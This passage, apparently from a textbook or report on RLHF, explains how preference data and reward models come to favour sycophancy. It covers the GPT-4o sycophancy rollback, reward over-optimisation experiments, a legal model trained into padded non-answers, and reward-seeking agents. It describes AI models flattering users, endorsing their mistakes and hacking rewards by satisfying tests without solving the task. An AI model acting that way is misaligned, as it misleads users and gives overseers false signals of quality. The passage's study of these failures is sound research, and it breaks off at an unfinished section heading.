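Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta repeated the search for a bias in three public datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that includes the comparisons above. Chatbot Arena contains votes from real users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. They used a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user.

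| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference (more − less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of this preference is harmless, because a good assistant should agree when the user's factual claim is correct. In those cases, the difference was about +14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. However, a reward model trained on them may learn to reward agreement in general. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the bias depends heavily on whom developers ask and how they ask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these datasets, so they could not measure how much of the bias would carry over.

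### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a bias in the reward makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

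$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1) - P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The denominator is always positive. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward have a positive covariance under the starting model, meaning that the answers with large weights are disproportionately the agreeing ones. If $p$ is the starting share of agreeing answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting answers, the change equals

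$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose that agreeing answers make up 30% of the starting model's outputs and that each scores 1 point higher than a correction. At β = 1, $m_1$ is 2.72 times $m_0$, and training raises the share to 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54%. If agreeing answers start at 1%, the same reward raises their share to only 2.7%. Training therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that seldom agrees with the user at the start, at least while the KL penalty is strong.

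| β | Agreement after training, from 30% | Agreement after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 60% |

When β is large, the average scores of the two groups determine whether agreement rises or falls. When β is smaller, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, the especially charming ones, score 5. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.5. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training at β = 5 lowers that to 29%, but training at β = 1 raises it to 71%. A developer who compared only the averages would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

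Shapira and colleagues derived a similar condition for best-of-n sampling, where the ranking of the answers matters rather than the size of their scores. Selection increases agreement with the user if answers that agree are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

### From raters' choices to the reward

The difference in average scores comes from one kind of comparison, in which a rater chooses between an answer that endorses the false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters and there is enough data, the difference in average reward equals

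$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}{1 - P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}})}\right],$$

where the average runs over all such pairs that the starting model might produce. The 1-point advantage in the example would arise if raters picked the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every pair.

$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters badly, the sign of $B$ may not even predict whether agreeing answers or corrections get the higher average reward.

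Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this. The large difference for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since its voters are users rating answers to their own prompts, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

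### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used questions from Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests an answer or doubts a correct one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 that gave the facts. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

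Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When best-of-n sampling was applied to a separate policy, choosing from more samples increased sycophancy in the selected answers on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO than before.

The 30 to 40% figure is only a rough guide to current systems. The reward models were small and fairly old. The instructions used to produce agreeing answers may also have made those answers warmer, and a reward model can score warmth highly whether or not the answer agrees with the user. In one prompt, the user asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue, so agreeing would not really be a mistake.

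Sharma and colleagues found that biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-n sampling on an earlier model, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often and was less influenced by suggested answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and imitation of example answers probably contributed too.

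### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, shows how this problem can get past a developer's checks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

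The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse which output training favours, as in the earlier example of test results and message scores. If the primary reward is higher for corrections but users rate agreement higher, putting enough weight on the ratings makes training favour agreement, even though neither signal has become more biased.

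OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users enjoyed.

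OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. Neither of its two accounts describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

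### What sycophantic advice does to users

Users may keep rewarding sycophancy even when it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 assistants endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The team also tested the assistants on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The assistants sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one case reported by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top Reddit reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

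Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical assistant. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

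| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the source for similar advice. Training on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that left people less willing to repair a relationship.

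The experiments had no neutral reply, because people often read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, not from sycophancy making them overconfident. The experiments also measured people's judgements and intentions right after one conversation, and these may not predict what people do later.

### How models scored in 2026

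Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to agree when it shouldn't. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to the bottom of that range. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

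Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Adding another person's profile instead made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly, so extra text alone does not explain the increase. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o failure included more personalisation, which these results suggest can make the problem worse.

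The wide range shows that developers can make models much less sycophantic, at least on this kind of test. The results are less useful for ranking the best models, because the language model that graded the answers disagreed with people on about 8% of the examples used to check its grading. The users and their messages were also synthetic, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

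### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues proposed a correction that subtracts a penalty λ whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the earlier example at β = 1, $m_1/m_0$ is 2.72, so λ is 1. This cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and leaves their share at 30%, where it was before training. The corrected reward produces the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF solution among all policies that do not increase agreement on the prompt, so it preserves as much as possible of what the reward teaches. But it only prevents an increase and does not reduce the agreement that was already there.

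Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so developers could use one value of λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This would limit the average rate of agreement, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Either version needs a detector that recognises when the user is wrong and when the answer endorses the mistake. Suppose the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers because they agree subtly, for example by leaving out an objection. These answers start at 3% of all outputs and keep their 1-point advantage. They grow to 8% at β = 1 and to 82% at β = 0.2, where training has replaced open agreement with subtle agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its errors.

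They did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. That is encouraging, but selecting among a fixed set of answers gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the detector than reinforcement learning does. Fein and colleagues' failed attempt to remove agreement bias from reward models, described earlier, also shows how hard it is to target only agreement with wrong answers.

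An easier remedy is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling with this version gave less sycophantic answers than with the ordinary reward model, but both were far from perfect on the hardest misconceptions. When the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the ordinary reward model still selected a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect grader would have done so about 25% of the time, because some sets of samples contained no truthful answer.

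### Is the fault built into preference training?

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that sycophancy is a structural fault that more preference data cannot remove. What makes one answer better than another depends on the user's knowledge, purpose and situation, and a choice between two answers records almost none of this. Agreement with the user often correlates with quality, so a reward model can easily learn to reward agreement instead of quality. Cheng recommends asking raters what is wrong with an answer, because errors such as false statements and contradictions can be checked one by one. Preferences would then cover only qualities such as tone and creativity.

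This argument identifies a real weakness, since more comparisons from the same raters would only measure their bias more precisely. But it does not show that every set of comparisons must favour sycophancy. Annotators for Community Alignment had almost no overall preference for agreement, and when users made mistaken moral claims, they slightly preferred less agreeable answers. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Cheng's paper contains no experiments. It claims that Claude is less sycophantic because it learned from written principles, but the study it cites gives this little support. In that study, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on nearly every question, and GPT-4 was the least swayed by users' suggestions.

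Written criteria can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each set of criteria, and on opposite criteria for comparison. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones. However, the researchers had deliberately selected values likely to cause this problem, and with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions.

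Better data and careful criteria can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking separately what the data rewards when users are right and when they are wrong. The structural argument is strongest for users' own ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people prefer sycophantic advice about their own conflicts, so collecting more of their ratings would strengthen the wrong signal. Developers need another source of judgement for those cases, such as independent raters who can check the facts.

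### How it might appear in agents

These studies tested written replies, so they do not show how common sycophancy is when a model acts over many turns. The same incentives could still affect an agent. Suppose the owner of the subscription program tells the coding agent to fix the 29 February crash by catching the error and skipping the customer. The crash would disappear, but those customers' subscriptions would never renew. A sycophantic agent would call this a good plan and spend the next 40 turns carrying it out. It might also undo a correct fix because the user doubted it, or approve the user's faulty code in a review.

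An agent is sycophantic when it hides or drops a justified objection, not when it warns the user and then follows their decision, because the user may have good reasons and has the right to choose. Hidden tests that check for renewal on 28 February would penalise the flawed plan whatever the user thought of it, but a thumbs-up given when the crash disappears would reward it. Many flawed plans, such as a poor choice of database or an unnecessary rewrite, pass every test at first and cause trouble only months later.

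Researchers could measure sycophancy by giving an agent the same task with a sound plan and with a flawed one, and counting how often it objects to each. Objections to the sound plan matter too, because training against sycophancy could otherwise produce an agent that argues with everything.

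## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised too hard?

Reward models inherit their raters' mistakes and add their own. Optimising a policy harder against a reward model can make those mistakes matter more. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. Lambert's *Over Optimization* quotes the later, better-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

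In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score. Raising it improves the policy's outputs until over-optimisation sets in. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting because the policy does get better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9*, but the reward no longer tracks what users want.

### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe two main ways this can happen. The first is selecting for noise. Suppose an output's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus a random error $e$ that has nothing to do with quality. The highest-scoring output is then probably both good and lucky. If $q$ and $e$ both follow a bell curve centred on 0, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

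$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If quality and error have equal variance, an output with a score of 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise slows true gains but cannot reverse them.

Optimisation can also lead the model to produce outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose raters compared closing messages of 20 to 100 words and usually preferred the longer ones because they explained more. The reward model may learn that longer is better, because its training data has no 1,000-word messages to show otherwise. Training then makes messages longer and longer. Once they contain more padding than explanation, quality falls while the score continues to rise. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very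 long answers to questions that needed short ones.

### An experiment with an artificial judge

Measuring over-optimisation takes a huge number of human ratings, because people would have to judge the policy repeatedly during training. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

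The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked a description of a tornado. Between those two answers, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Results for single prompts were erratic, but the averages followed simple curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was approximately

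$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

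To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the slope of the curve to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
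| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −1.25 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top. Stopping at 10 nats gives up only 5% of the best possible gain, and continuing to 40 loses 7%. But by 148 nats the policy is no better than before training, and after that it is worse.

These distances apply only to reinforcement learning, which by Lambert's estimate moves the policy about ten times as far as best-of-n does for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

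### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, over-optimisation began later and was less severe. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same across reward model sizes, while $b$ fell steadily as the models grew. Small changes in $b$ have large effects. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the best true reward by 25%.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

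A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

The most surprising result was that adding a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of their other experiments, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty made training settle closer to that policy, so it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

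### What an artificial judge cannot show about people

A gold reward model defines what counts as good, so the experiment cannot show where the gold model is wrong. Out of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy scored one about potholes highest. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, slightly more than it gave "A sponge", so the experiment counts it as an improvement, though most people would probably disagree.

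The same applies to mistakes that most raters share, such as believing confident false claims. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this mismatch between labels and what people want. Their gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, and it belonged to the same family of models as the proxies, so they may have shared mistakes. The curves could therefore understate the harm that the same amount of optimisation would do with real raters.

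Lambert describes a similar check that Anthropic ran on real human comparisons in 2022. It split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that model stopped carrying over to the other, so over-optimisation also happens with human data. But both models learned from the same kind of raters. If the policy exploited a mistake that most raters make, both scores would rise and the check would not detect the problem.

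### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, as the 2024 summarisation experiments described earlier showed. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β and used GPT-4 to judge how often each policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results do not single out the logarithmic form. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, while DPO can keep widening it. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation, so the policies were not just exploiting a preference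 for long summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the fault arises because the comparisons constrain the policy so little. Suppose the reference policy writes messages A and B equally often, one rater prefers A to B, and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also writes A and B equally often. A policy that writes each half the time meets this condition, but so does one that writes each 1% of the time and spends the other 98% on message C, which nobody has rated.

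### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence in nats, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

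The formula comes from a simple selection problem. Suppose the true quality of outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ random outputs is then at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ better than average. A policy that may move $K$ nats from its starting point can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ outputs, which limits its gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data sets another limit. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs, and only a share $p$ of them tells us anything about a given prompt. Nobody can choose better than the best of those, so

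$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues proved that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

Ten times more data therefore helps little. Between 30,000 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows from 3.21 to 3.55, or 11%. The true percentage depends on $p$, which is hard to measure, but the returns diminish sharply for any value of $p$.

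The law also suggests when to stop optimising. $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, so ten times more data justifies only $\log 10 = 2.3$ more nats. For best-of-n, that means about ten times as many samples. Stopping earlier wastes some of the data, while going further risks over-optimisation. The formula levels off and never falls because it describes the best possible use of the data, but a real reward model can do worse.

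To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward. With the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this number, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The $\log M$ curve fit slightly better than the square-root curve when labels were noisy, but the square-root curve fit better for the two larger proxies. The results therefore support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

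Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy, without training a policy or using human preferences. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a developer training with PPO cannot calculate an exact stopping point from the formula.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A reward can also produce side effects that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

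The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

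OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The designers had wanted playful language, and creature metaphors were an easy way to earn the reward.

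Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the instructions, and describes a feedback loop that can strengthen such habits. When rewarded outputs contain a verbal tic, the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for it to imitate, which makes the tic more common still. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

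OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, so its explanation of the spread rests on matching trends and on what it found in the training data. The goblins were harmless and easy to count, but a habit such as sounding slightly too certain could spread the same way and would be much harder to notice.

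### The legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately created a more damaging case in *Better Call Reward*. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward for sounding like a lawyer. The reward combined the number of citations (weight 1), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the answer (0.3). Correctness had no effect on it.

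| Measured on 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Replies with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The policy mostly stopped giving an answer. It was supposed to end each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the software cut off every reply at 256 tokens. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens, so the policy reached the limit before giving its answer. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether it had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer, because they did not run a test with a higher limit.

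The results also don't show whether the model's legal reasoning got worse. When the trained model answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, its accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five. The experiment used a single training run and a deliberately poor reward, so it shows how a policy can exploit surface features, not how often this happens in practice. Training included a KL penalty (β = 0.02), but this didn't prevent the collapse.

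The experiment also shows how a monitor can fail along with the reward. The researchers designed a score to detect answers that looked impressive whether or not they were correct. The score depended almost entirely on length, so it rose nearly to its maximum for almost every reply and could no longer distinguish good replies from bad ones. A second check tested whether citations had a plausible format. It found 12 case names in one set of the trained model's replies and passed them all, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Finding out which cases existed required searching a legal database.

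Sahoo and Shenk suggest putting the answer first, capping the reward for length, penalising replies without an answer and counting only citations that a database confirms. They also suggest rewarding correct answers, but this bonus would have to exceed about 2 points for a short, correct reply to compete. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their reward, while the long replies late in training averaged about 1.0.

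### Using several reward models

When a policy exploits an error in one reward model, a second may not share that error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and data order. They combined the scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The last two are pessimistic because they score an output lower when the reward models disagree about it.

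Suppose four reward models see through a padded closing message but one greatly overrates it:

| Message | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Padded | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average favours the padded message, while both pessimistic scores favour the clear one.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to judge a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final true score was about 30% higher than that of single reward models. When they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement, the advantage grew to about 75%. Part of this gain comes from avoiding the single models' decline at the end. Optimising the pessimistic scores led to no over-optimisation in either case, but optimising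 the plain average did when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large (β = 0.2), and the policy learned much less. Using four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

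The drawback is that running several reward models takes more compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore tries to estimate uncertainty from a single one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic method can beat ordinary best-of-n sampling, but only in a deliberately simplified setting. Pessimism also works only when the reward models disagree, so it does not protect against mistakes that all of them learned from the same raters.

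### Stopping early and collecting fresh comparisons

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and its timing need not be exact because the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve is flat. It avoids the decline but does not raise the peak. It also requires a measure of quality that the policy is not being trained on, such as new human ratings, because the proxy score does not show the decline. A KL penalty automatically limits how far the policy moves from the initial model, but *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) points out that it also restricts what the policy can learn.

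A developer can instead pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and train a new reward model on them. Outputs that were unfamiliar to the old reward model are then part of the new one's training data. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the total true reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

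In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the true reward from 1.79 to 4.28. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Fresh comparisons also don't recover the gains lost to noise, which the formula includes in $a$.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, again using a gold model as the judge. With a single round, the true score turned negative beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time kept a positive score at that distance. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

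Each new reward model worked best when trained on the comparisons from all rounds, partly because it had more data. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was safest. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Restarting training helps only if the starting model doesn't already have the problem. GPT-5.5 learned from examples that contained goblins, so developers who reuse a model's outputs also have to check them for habits that an earlier reward encouraged.

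## Do agents learn to pursue the grader instead of the task?

Training can make a policy mention goblins more often, or pad its legal answers until they never reach a conclusion, even if the policy doesn't represent a grader. Outputs that earned reward became more common. An agent might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing that.

That disposition is reward-seeking, whereas reward hacking is a behaviour, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that neither implies the other. The coding agent with the 29 February bug could show any combination of the two:

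| | Does the task | Hacks the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not reward-seeking | Fixes the renewal code because the user wants it fixed | Skips difficult tests out of habit |
| Reward-seeking | Fixes the renewal code because it expects the hidden tests to check it | Writes code that only satisfies the tests |

Both agents in the middle column produce the same patch, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If the reward-seeking agent believed that the hidden tests leave out 29 February, it would have no reason to fix the bug.

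### How often agents hack their rewards

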